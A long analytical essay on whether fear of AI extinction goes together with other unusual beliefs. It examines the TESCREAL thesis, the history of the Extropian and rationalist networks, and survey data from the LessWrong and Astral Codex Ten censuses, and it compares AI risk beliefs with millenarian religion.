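MIRI's general reply was that beliefs often cluster "because they're driven by similar underlying principles, but they remain distinct beliefs." The reply's author added that anyone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who described the future accurately would have had to make a few extreme-sounding predictions, and that if AI will matter as much, it would be strange if it had no extreme consequences.

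This answer is clearly right if Cegłowski's charge is read strictly, as saying that a believer in AI risk "must" accept the rest. Each of the other beliefs needs at least one premise that belief in AI risk does not need.

The reply also explains why the beliefs might cluster for respectable reasons. Suppose two people agree that a cure for ageing this century has a 50 per cent chance if a helpful superintelligence arrives and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. One thinks such a superintelligence is 80 per cent likely this century, and the other thinks it is 5 per cent likely. The first should then give a cure a 41 per cent chance and the second about 7 per cent. The first is nearly six times as confident of a cure, even though they agree about medicine and neither has joined a group.

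MIRI's answer gives an example of what a person can consistently believe, but only surveys can show what believers usually believe. It also relies on shared principles, which can explain why beliefs occur together only when those beliefs rest on the same principles. Yudkowsky's *Sequences* also argue at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which all the possible outcomes of a measurement happen, each in a different branch of reality. That interpretation has no particular bearing on whether machines will become smarter than people. If it turned out to be unusually popular among those who fear AI, the natural explanation would be that they had read the same author.

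### From the Extropians to the AI companies

A lot of history supports the social explanation. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised transhumanist movement, in 1988. Globaia describes the institute's creed as libertarian, with intelligence, order and lifespan expanding without limit and the future shaped by free markets. The institute's mailing list became a meeting place for people who wanted to discuss these ideas, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were all active Extropians in the 1990s.

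Many Extropians were also interested in cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Max More later ran Alcor, a cryonics company in Arizona. Cryonics is older than the Extropians and doesn't depend on AI, since any sufficiently advanced medicine could revive people. But a customer has to hope that someone will eventually be able to repair a frozen brain, and superintelligence makes that easier to imagine. A shared premise and a shared social circle would each produce this overlap, and it is hard to say which contributed more.

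In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, to bring superintelligence about sooner. The institute turned to preventing a disaster only after he concluded that superintelligence would be dangerous by default. Between 2006 and 2012 it ran a series of conferences called the Singularity Summit, partly with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote most of *The Sequences* on a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong.

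Effective altruism had different origins. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, and the movement's first concern was global poverty. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was also in Oxford, and for some years the two organisations shared a building. Some effective altruists came to think that most of the people they could help hadn't been born yet, and the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, now ranks AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list.

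The network also helped to start the AI companies. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded MIRI, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and mattered to the decision to start OpenAI.

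The same few dozen names recur over thirty years, which makes it plausible that ideas passed between them but doesn't show in which direction. People who already wanted to live forever had good reason to join a mailing list on the subject. The central idea also has a source outside the network. In 1965, before the Extropians existed, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

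### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres made the most ambitious attempt to turn this history into an argument in their paper on the TESCREAL bundle, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's 2025 summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on texts by leading figures in the race, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and the scholarly literature on eugenics and transhumanism. The seven ideologies are listed below, with dates and descriptions from Globaia's digest.

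| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; the movement dates from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a break in human history | The word in 1991, Kurzweil's bestseller in 2005 |
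| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans should spread into space and re-engineer the universe | *A Cosmist Manifesto* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train their reasoning, and AI matters greatly to the future | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People can measure good and should do as much of it as possible | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Oxford, late 2010s |

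According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. First, the ideologies descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and their communities still overlap. Second, the ideologies share an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Third, discriminatory attitudes are pervasive among their members. Fourth, the ideologies have great influence because billionaires who hold them or share their vision of the future have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

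The eugenics claim depends on a distinction between two waves of eugenics. In the first, which began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. This wave declined in the 1970s. The second started in the 1990s, when biotechnology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Its advocates say that individuals would choose enhancement for themselves and that no state would impose it. Gebru and Torres doubt that the second wave is fully separate from the first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, argues that the racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of first-wave eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

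They point out that Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia's digest says he developed the idea as president, from 1959 to 1962. That can't be quite right if he popularised the word in 1957, but he had supported eugenics for decades by then. They also cite the Extropian mailing list, where in 1996 leading figures ranked races by intelligence and some members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as neo-Nazis. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages and apologised for it in January 2023.

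Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks also lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children. Its inclusion alongside nuclear war is damaging, although Bostrom added that other developments would probably make the issue moot before slow genetic change could matter. The most telling evidence is former effective altruist Carla Cremer's account of PELTIV, a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people. It deducted points for an IQ of 100, and gave low value to work on poverty or climate and the highest value to work on AI.

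These cases show that some influential people in the network were preoccupied with IQ and sometimes openly racist. A collection of quotations, however ugly, can't show how many members share these attitudes, so it can't support the claim that they are "pervasive."

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it should and shouldn't do. They add that such systems use up resources, and that companies present themselves as protectors of humanity to avoid responsibility for the damage they do now. They want engineers to build well-defined systems with limited purposes. This is a serious objection to AGI, but it doesn't depend on the genealogy, because a system without a defined purpose would be just as hard to test if the ideas behind it had no connection to eugenics.

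The thesis has been influential. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which describes the dispute between AI ethics and alignment research, reports that some in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to the whole AI safety movement and argues that the humanity the movement wants to save excludes Black and marginalised people.

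### Builders and opponents in one bundle

Gebru and Torres count both Andreessen and Yudkowsky as TESCREALists, although Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths and Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely. Brennan uses the pair to show what is right and wrong with the label. Both men assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get strange quickly, that AI will largely determine how it goes, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares noticing these shared assumptions to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would first notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech.

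On this view, the bundle is a set of background assumptions that are useful for an outsider to know about. Brennan objects that Torres treats it as a single creed and assumes that anyone who accepts one part accepts the rest. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. They call following an argument only up to some point "getting off the crazy train", and they differ on where to stop. The essay appeared in a magazine close to effective altruism, so Brennan is defending the movement from the inside, but also knows the people in it.

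Torres argues that the builders and the opponents want much the same future. In an article that DAIR quotes, Torres compared effective accelerationism with effective altruism and concluded that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." The two movements disagree about how dangerous it is to get there. Truthdig reported that Andreessen once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, though he may have been joking.

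If the same vision leads Andreessen to speed AI up and Yudkowsky to demand a worldwide ban, then something other than the vision has to explain why anyone is building AGI. *Whose Safety?* suggests that the fear of apocalypse itself makes people want to build AGI first. That doesn't fit Yudkowsky, but it does fit some founders of AI companies, who have said that a dangerous technology had better be in careful hands.

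Other motives could also explain the pursuit of AGI. One is profit, which a company can want without holding any view about posthumans. AI Now Institute points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Another is the ambition to build a generally intelligent machine, which is as old as the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers took up the term AGI because they felt colleagues working on chess and other single tasks had forgotten the original goal.

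Gebru and Torres can reply that the people who revived the goal were often transhumanists. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at Legg's suggestion, and the TESCREAL paper documents that Goertzel wanted to create "transhuman AGI". This is good evidence that transhumanism influenced the modern pursuit of AGI, particularly in the years when few respectable laboratories would work on it, but much weaker evidence that transhumanism drives the race today, now that the largest companies in the world have joined.

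### Disagreements inside the bundle

In June 2023, James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym TESCREAL from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argued that it treats a varied set of philosophies, some of them incompatible, as a single plot by Silicon Valley's elite. They wanted the left to develop its own futurism. Both made the case again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

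Hughes has long been part of this disagreement. In a passage that Carrico quoted in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), he described "technoprogressives" who supported a basic income and thought automation would free people from labour only if they acted collectively. He traced their ideas to Tom Paine and the utopian socialists. The Extropians wanted to achieve the same thing through free markets. Carrico still treated Hughes's wing as a more progressive version of the same cult.

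Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory goes too far. They describe overlapping memberships, funders and boards, most of them public, which can be explained without a secret plan. Nearly every label in the TESCREAL acronym except cosmism fits Bostrom at some point in his career, and most fit Yudkowsky. Cosmism is the weakest part of the grouping. Brennan treats it as a near-synonym of extropianism, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

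Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, not that everyone in the movements believes all of them. As Jaiswal reports, they accept that some people working on AGI don't subscribe to the ideologies or notice how close they are to them. This answers the objection that members disagree, but it makes the thesis harder to use in the clustering argument, because Premise 1 concerns what individual believers think. If a person can help to build AGI, or fear it, without holding the rest of the bundle, then we can't infer what that person believes from the bundle's existence.

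The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the account was highly polemical and ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the objection about other strands.

### What descent can prove

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects to judging an idea by where it came from, which is the genetic fallacy. John Rawls, probably the most influential political philosopher of the last century, said things in favour of eugenics, yet few people would discard every idea that descends from his. The post also complains that this reasoning taints donations for malaria nets because one of the people behind one of the words in the acronym TESCREAL was a eugenicist.

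This is a fair criticism of the argument from ancestry, but Gebru and Torres also claim that the old attitudes survive among people building AGI now. That claim can't be a genetic fallacy, because it concerns the present. It needs present-day evidence such as PELTIV, rather than historical evidence such as Huxley's presidency.

The genealogical argument can also be used against the critics who make it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarianism, the expectation of a sudden and total transformation of the world, to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. It argues that their criticism echoes one side of an old Christian argument about whether progress can bring about the kingdom of God. Even if that is correct, it is a poor reason to dismiss what Gebru and Torres say about AI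 companies, just as Huxley's eugenics is a poor reason to dismiss what Bostrom says about machines.

Where a belief came from matters when people inherit it without checking it. If Extropians assumed in 1995 that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase without limit, and people in the network have repeated it since because everyone they know does, then their agreement is little more evidence than one person's belief. That would support premise 2. To show that this happened, a historian would have to find where the assumption entered the network, who examined it, and whether people who met the idea elsewhere reached the same view. The TESCREAL paper establishes many of the connections such a study would start from.

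### Becker's alternative

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) covers many of the same people as Gebru and Torres, but relies less on where their ideas came from. Becker argues that their promises are connected and also mostly wrong. For example, he describes the physical and biological obstacles to settling Mars, and objects to Kurzweil extending exponential curves indefinitely. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wants people to move into space so that growth can continue. Becker answers that exponential growth would exhaust the resources of space too, much sooner than most people imagine.

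He argues that the ideas go together because they share an appeal. They reduce every problem to a technical one, which suits people who are good at technology, and they justify endless growth, which suits people who own technology companies. They also promise an escape from all limits, including death. On this account, the same set of ideas would appeal to a billionaire who had never heard of the Extropian mailing list.

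Becker's explanation gives a cause of the kind premise 2 requires, and that cause can operate among people who don't share a mailing list. Becker also tests the beliefs themselves, so a reader who doubts his account of people's motives can still weigh his objections about Mars. But a theory about attraction explains hope better than fear. It accounts well for the views of Bezos, Kurzweil and Andreessen, and less well for those of Coxon, who resigned to warn people about the work.

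## What surveys show about co-occurring beliefs

Becker, Gebru and Torres all explain why unusual beliefs about the future go together. Premise 1 of the clustering argument is that they do. To support this premise, a critic needs to compare how common an unusual belief is among people who fear AI and among people who don't. If the belief is equally common in both groups, it isn't associated with fear of AI, even if most people in both groups hold it.

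Critics often give only one number, such as the share of a well-known community that wants to be frozen at death. An invented example shows why that isn't enough to link cryonics with fear of AI. Suppose 700 of a community's 1,000 members fear AI, as do 4,000 of the 10,000 people outside it. Cryonics appeals to 30 per cent of the community and 1 per cent of the people outside it, and in each group it is equally popular among those who fear AI and those who don't.

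| | Fear AI | Of these, favour cryonics | Don't fear AI | Of these, favour cryonics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 700 | 210 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Public | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 6,000 | 60 (1%) |
| Both together | 4,700 | 250 (5.3%) | 6,300 | 150 (2.4%) |

Within the community, people who fear AI and people who don't are equally likely to favour cryonics, and the same is true among the public. But when a pollster pools the two groups, people who fear AI are more than twice as likely to favour cryonics. This happens because community members are more likely than the public to hold each view, so they make up 15 per cent of the people who fear AI and only 5 per cent of the people who don't.

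Premise 1, taken literally, is true of this imaginary population, but it doesn't help the critic much. Of the 4,700 people who fear AI, 4,000 have never had anything to do with the community and hold the same views on cryonics as their neighbours. Flaws in how the community forms its beliefs are no reason to discount those 4,000 people's beliefs. A critic who wants the premise to apply to people who fear AI in general has to compare members who fear AI with members who don't, and outsiders who fear AI with outsiders who don't.

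### The LessWrong censuses

LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009. The latest census ran from December 2025 to January 2026, but as of June 2026 the forum's *Surveys* index listed no results from it. The most recent published figures come from the 2024 census, which 279 people answered. The table compares them with figures from two earlier years.

| | 2014 | 2023 | 2024 |
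|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,503 | 558 | 279 |
| Signed up for cryonics, or would like to | 30.8% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Prefer polyamory | 15.1% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Have more than one partner | 5.3% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Most of the people in the cryonics row have taken no steps to arrange it. In 2024, only 13 respondents, 5 per cent of those who answered, had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Only a minority preferred polyamory (having several partners with everyone's knowledge), while 55 per cent preferred monogamy and most of the rest had no preference. The organisers didn't ask a matched group of outsiders the same questions, so the censuses can't show exactly how unusual these figures are. But hardly anyone in the general population has arranged to be frozen, so 5 per cent is very high, even if the true share is half that.

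It is less clear that these people believe in cryonics. The LessWrong survey asks respondents to estimate the chance that an average person frozen today will one day return to life, provided no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first (Brain Preservation Foundation, *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*). The most common answer in 2014 was 10 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. Andy McKenzie's *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* (2024) breaks down the 2023 answers by interest in cryonics. The median was 5 per cent among people with no interest, 17.5 per cent among people who had signed up, and highest, at 30 per cent, among people who wanted to sign up but kept putting it off.

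So a typical customer thinks cryonics will probably fail and pays for it anyway, which is odd but isn't the faith in resurrection that Cegłowski described. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, found a similar pattern in 2012 when he split the answers by how long people had been on the forum. According to *LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, about a sixth of the veterans had signed up and none of the newcomers had, yet the veterans gave cryonics a lower chance of working. If long membership made people more credulous, the veterans' estimates should have been higher. Members seem to become more willing to act on a long shot over time, or else people who are already willing are more likely to stay.

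That split also shows how much the results depend on who responds. The organiser recruits volunteers through an open post on the forum. In the invitation to the latest round, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, he welcomed people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent" and called them "a fantastic active control group". But they also read the forum and chose to take part, so they aren't a control group in the usual sense.

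Respondents are mostly committed users of the site. In 2024 about half had taken an earlier census, and 41 per cent had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's *Sequences*. The organiser noted that 27 per cent had written a post that reached the front page, which he took as an obvious sign that his sample was not typical of the site's users. In 2012 veterans were much more likely to have signed up for cryonics, so a sample with many veterans probably overstates how common it is among ordinary readers. The number of respondents has also fallen by nine-tenths from 3,083 in 2016, so changes in the results from year to year may only reflect changes in who responds.

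### Which unusual beliefs, and which not

Other fringe beliefs are rare in the censuses. In 2024, 89 per cent of respondents called themselves atheists or agnostics, although 63 per cent came from families they described as theist. The median estimate for the chance of supernatural events was 0.1 per cent. The organiser included a question about the flat Earth to catch people giving silly answers, and nobody put the probability that the Earth is flat above 4.2 per cent. In 2023, the average agreement that the Moon landing was faked was 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5.

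The survey answers count against the explanation that people who fear AI will believe anything. People who were generally credulous would probably accept some strange claims that are unfashionable in their own circle. The respondents instead take seriously a narrow range of ideas, nearly all of which assume that the world is physical and that technology can change it a great deal. In 2024 the median estimate was 15 per cent that we live in a simulation and 50 per cent that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. The popularity of many worlds is probably related to shared reading of *The Sequences*. But answers varied more than one would expect of a creed, with a quarter of those who answered putting the probability of many worlds at 20 per cent or less and another quarter at 75 per cent or more.

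The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that more religious respondents were less interested in being frozen. People who worked with computers were more interested, and people in biology, neuroscience and statistics were less interested. The lower interest among biologists and neuroscientists is some evidence against cryonics, because they can judge what freezing does to a brain better than programmers can. It is weaker evidence against AI risk, a subject on which programmers have some relevant knowledge.

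The censuses are also a rough check on the TESCREAL bundle. In 2023 the forum's staff asked people how strongly they identified with several labels, from 1 to 7. For "rationalist", 78 per cent chose 5 or higher, compared with 44 per cent for "effective altruist" and 43 per cent for "longtermist". These figures are high for labels that most people have never heard of, so the overlap that Gebru and Torres describe is real. But more than half of respondents on the rationalists' main forum did not identify strongly with longtermism, which supports Brennan's objection to treating the bundle as a single creed.

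### Fear of AI inside the community

These results don't yet show an association between fear of AI and anything else. The organiser of the 2024 census asked how likely it was that any catastrophe, including nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, would wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, not how likely AI was to kill everyone. The median answer was 30 per cent. The 2023 version is even less useful for this purpose because its heading referred to the chance of a catastrophe, while its text referred to the chance of avoiding one.

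The 2024 census asked respondents whether they belonged to the AI alignment community. Of those who answered, 24 per cent (62 people) said yes, 29 per cent said "sorta" and 47 per cent (123 people) said no. The published tallies don't compare interest in cryonics between the "yes" and "no" groups, though anyone with the data could. With groups this small, only a large difference would stand out from chance.

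The nearest thing to a published test is much older and comes from a LessWrong discussion of one of the early censuses. Someone suggested that people who expected an existential catastrophe might therefore think cryonics was unlikely to work. Another user checked the answers of more than 750 people and reported that the two estimates were uncorrelated. This matches the community row of the invented example, where interest in cryonics is high but no higher among people who expect disaster. The result is limited because it concerns catastrophe in general and dates from a time when few people outside the forum thought about AI risk.

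Surveying only a community's members can also distort the correlation between beliefs. Suppose people join LessWrong because they care about either AI or life extension. Then a member who doesn't care about AI must have come for life extension, so members who don't fear AI will look unusually keen on cryonics. A real link in the wider population could therefore disappear or even reverse inside the forum. The missing correlation is decent evidence that members don't treat the two ideas as a package, but it is poor evidence about people outside the forum.

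A comparison over time avoids part of this problem. Each census asks in what year the Singularity will occur. Between 2016 and 2022 the answers moved decades closer, and the 2022 median was earlier than at least three quarters of the 2016 answers. By 2024 the median was 2040. Over roughly the same years, interest in cryonics barely moved, and the average estimate that it works stayed between 21 and 23 per cent in 2014, 2023 and 2024. If the two beliefs were closely linked, a large shift in one should have affected the other. The people answering changed between those years, and the cryonics question has no deadline, so expecting an earlier Singularity needn't raise the estimate. Still, the dates most likely shifted because AI improved very fast, which has nothing to do with cryonics.

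### Astral Codex Ten and effective altruism

Nearly every year, Alexander runs a larger survey of a neighbouring group, the readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took part, about 5,500 of whom agreed to make their answers public for anyone to download. These respondents are also volunteers, and they overlap heavily with LessWrong's. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 48 per cent of the 186 people in that year's LessWrong census had also taken Alexander's survey, so similar findings from the two surveys would not be independent.

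The blog's readership is more mixed than the forum's, which makes it better suited to a test. In the 2025 survey, 13 per cent of readers identified as rationalists, 44 per cent said "sorta" and 44 per cent said no. A researcher could therefore repeat the invented example's comparison with real data, comparing readers who fear AI with readers who don't, separately among rationalists and non-rationalists. Alexander's write-up doesn't include this comparison or report on cryonics or religion. He also removed some sex-related questions from the public file to protect readers' privacy, so it may not be possible to make the comparison for polyamory.

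Alexander's survey suggests that a community's loudest members can give a false impression of the rest. From the comments on his blog, he had the impression that his readers wanted savage punishments for crime. In the survey, 86 per cent wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and two-thirds wanted a month or less for someone caught for the tenth time. Alexander misjudged his own readers after years of reading their comments, so a critic working from a few memorable posts can make the same mistake.

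Alexander had also heard wild rumours about ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, and asked readers who had used it to describe what happened. Only 113 people, about 2 per cent of the sample, had used it, and 37 of them wrote a response. Sixteen of the 37 said it hadn't been very interesting. One wrote that it had "obliterated my atheism", and another credited it with curing an autoimmune disease, which are the kind of stories that end up in magazine articles about strange subcultures.

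Effective altruists have also surveyed themselves, and the LessWrong index lists rounds from 2014 to 2020. A brief search found no published table from those surveys that shows how concern about AI relates to cryonics, polyamory or religion. The best available figures are indirect. Among the 2024 LessWrong respondents, 26 per cent called themselves effective altruists without qualification, as did 12 per cent of Alexander's readers. These figures measure how far the communities overlap, not what the effective altruists among them believe.

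### Tests by psychologists

Psychologists could settle the question for the general public with standard questionnaires for paranormal belief, religiosity, personality and conspiracy mentality, which is a general readiness to suspect that secret groups control events. For example, *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, the study behind one of these questionnaires, found a correlation of 0.46 between conspiracy mentality and paranormal belief, after allowing for sex. This means that one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. That is a strong link by the standards of the field, but it still leaves many people who believe in telepathy and distrust conspiracy theories.

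The same brief search found no study that tests whether belief in human extinction by AI is associated with conspiracy mentality, religiosity, paranormal belief, personality or exposure to science fiction. There may be one, but critics who assert premise 1 don't cite it. Several studies are similar enough that people could mistake them for such a test.

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) tested how far 238 participants believed predictions about their own behaviour from AI, astrology or a personality assessment. Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions were. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), apparently a longer account of the same work, describes the other measures: a 15-item scale covering traditional religion, spiritualism, precognition and superstition, and short scales for gullibility and attitude to AI.

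People who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones too, and paranormal belief strongly predicted trust in predictions from every source. People who thought more analytically were no more sceptical of astrology and no more inclined to prefer the AI. The word "superintelligence" in the paper's title is a play on words. Participants didn't have to say whether machines will surpass people or kill them, so the results don't show that belief in superintelligence goes with superstition. The researchers measured credulity towards AI products, by testing whether someone who trusts a horoscope will also trust a computer that makes the same sort of forecast. People who fear AI might be less inclined than others to believe what a chatbot says about their character, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

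*Attitudes towards AI* introduces a 12-item questionnaire that places each person on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, and relates the scores to personality and conspiracy mentality. The scale is sensible for measuring general attitudes, but it can't separate fear of extinction from other reasons for disliking AI. Someone who dislikes AI for taking illustrators' jobs and someone who expects it to kill everyone would both score as averse. Amodei, who thinks AI may cure most diseases and may also cause a catastrophe, would be hard to place on this scale.

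*Suspicious of AI?*, the closest study in subject, divides conspiracy theories about AI into two types, one in which powerful people use AI for ends such as tracking citizens, and another in which AI itself may eventually control humanity. The second type makes premise 1 hard to test. The study defines a conspiracy theory as involving a malicious group that plots in secret, but the usual argument for AI risk involves no such group. If researchers score agreement that AI may take control as a conspiracy belief, people who fear AI will score high on conspiracy belief by definition, and the resulting association won't be evidence of what else they believe.

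The study also draws on earlier research in which people became more likely to believe in conspiracies when they felt their existence was threatened. This suggests that belief in AI risk could lead to conspiracy beliefs, rather than the reverse. A person might conclude on good grounds that AI is dangerous, feel threatened, and become more suspicious of governments and companies. A one-time survey would show that the two attitudes occur together, but not which came first.

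A proper test would be hard to run because the beliefs in question are so rare. If cryonics appeals to 1 per cent of people who don't fear AI and 2 per cent of people who do, a pollster needs about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and most opinion polls have fewer respondents than that in total.

Careless answers are a worse problem than sample size, because they can make unrelated beliefs look linked. In the 2023 LessWrong census, two people said they were practically certain that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and polls of the public get joke answers too. Suppose that 100 people in a sample of 10,000 say yes to everything. Among the other 9,900, 40 per cent fear AI, and 1 per cent favour cryonics whether they fear AI or not. The poll would then show that 3.4 per cent of people who fear AI favour cryonics, compared with 1 per cent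 of the rest. More than two-thirds of those who appeared to hold both views would be people who had said yes to everything.

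## The comparison with apocalyptic religion and conspiracy theory

Most of the 2024 LessWrong respondents were atheists or agnostics, but Cegłowski argued that belief in superintelligence can give even committed atheists the comforts of faith. In his talk on Idle Words, he called it "a clever hack" because believers don't have to start with God and instead imagine building something that does everything God does. Most critics who compare the belief to religion are thinking specifically of millenarianism.

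### The marks of a millenarian movement

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) uses the historian Frederic Baumgartner's definition of millenarian belief, whose followers expect a fundamental transformation of society that will change everything. Some scholars use "millenarianism" for a violent arrival of the new age and "millennialism" for a peaceful one. Four beliefs recur in this literature and in the polemics that draw on it: that the change is near and total, that it will save humanity or doom it, that a small group knows what is coming and will bring it about or at least survive it, and that people have to act at once.

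The Panacea Society, an English sect, had all four. Geraci and Robinson (2019) tell its story in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. The society began in 1919, when Mabel Barltrop and three followers declared that she was the daughter of God. Wealthy single women and widows bought houses in Bedford to be near her and the Garden of Eden, which they believed had been there. They campaigned for the bishops of England to open a sealed box of prophecies, which they thought held the secret of eternal peace. The bishops ignored them, and nobody has opened the box. The last member died in 2012, after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return.

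### Paradise and extinction

People who expect paradise from superintelligence and people who expect extinction match these marks in different places.

| Mark | Expecting paradise | Expecting extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Near and total change | Kurzweil: Singularity by 2045 | Coxon: possibly by the end of the decade; Yudkowsky and Soares: total, but they give no date |
| Humanity saved or doomed | Saved, perhaps with immortality | Doomed, with no survivors |
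| A group that knows, and brings the change about or survives it | The people building AI bring it about | Some people saw the danger early, but they expect to die with everyone else |
| Urgency | Delay costs lives | Governments must act before someone builds it |

The largest difference is that Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors, not even among people who agree with their book. A millenarian catastrophe normally clears the way for a purified world in which the faithful are rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to prevent the transformation, whereas the Panaceans longed for it. Kurzweil fits the millenarian pattern much better, since he expects the transformation, welcomes it and believes he will never die.

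Thelot gets a closer match by combining the two sides. The essay describes a six-stage plot: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people live in imperfect bodies, they are promised that technology will free them, and automation throws society into turmoil. A misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, a researcher works out how to control it, and people live forever as digital minds. But the promise comes mainly from Kurzweil and Moravec, and the threat mainly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

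Amodei comes closer than most to believing the whole sequence of cataclysm and then paradise, because he expects both great benefits and great danger. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise". Amodei doesn't accept this part, which is what makes the plot millenarian, because he thinks that with enough care people can have the benefits without the disaster.

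The idea of an elect is harder to judge. Cegłowski complained of "comic-book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save the world through technology. That description fits AI founders who think they are the careful ones, but not a public campaign for a ban. Thelot uses "the elect" to mean the rich, who might be the only people able to afford longer lives or uploaded minds. That concern is about who benefits from a technology, and it would matter just as much without any parallel to apocalyptic religion.

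Urgency is the weakest of these signs, because anyone who believes a danger is close will be in a hurry, whether the danger is a flood or the Last Judgment.

### What scholars of religion found

Robert Geraci made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), whichqualifies three elements shared by popular science books on robotics and AI and early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The writers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect a transformation that will let people live there in purified bodies. In the AI books, chiefly by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the alienation is frustration with minds that learn slowly and bodies that die. The new world is virtual, and people enter it by copying themselves into machines.

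In a book two years later he added a division of the universe into mind and body, which the AI writers match with software and hardware. He also found a two-stage history. In the Christian version, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In the AI version, technology first produces a paradise on Earth, and then machine intelligence replaces biological life and spreads across the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire".

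So many details match that coincidence is an unlikely explanation, at least for these books. Geraci and Robinson go further and describe the structure as borrowed. Moravec and Kurzweil were sensible writers to choose because they did more than anyone to popularise the idea, but both are hopeful. The three premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book include no heavenly world or purified body, so Geraci's comparison applies much less to that book. Comparing texts also cannot show what their readers believed.

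Syed Mustafa Ali, writing in the 2019 symposium, objected that Geraci had left out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson call the objection powerful in their introduction. In an extract from a later book, published in ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci connects medieval apocalyptic thinking with Europe's encounters with Muslims.

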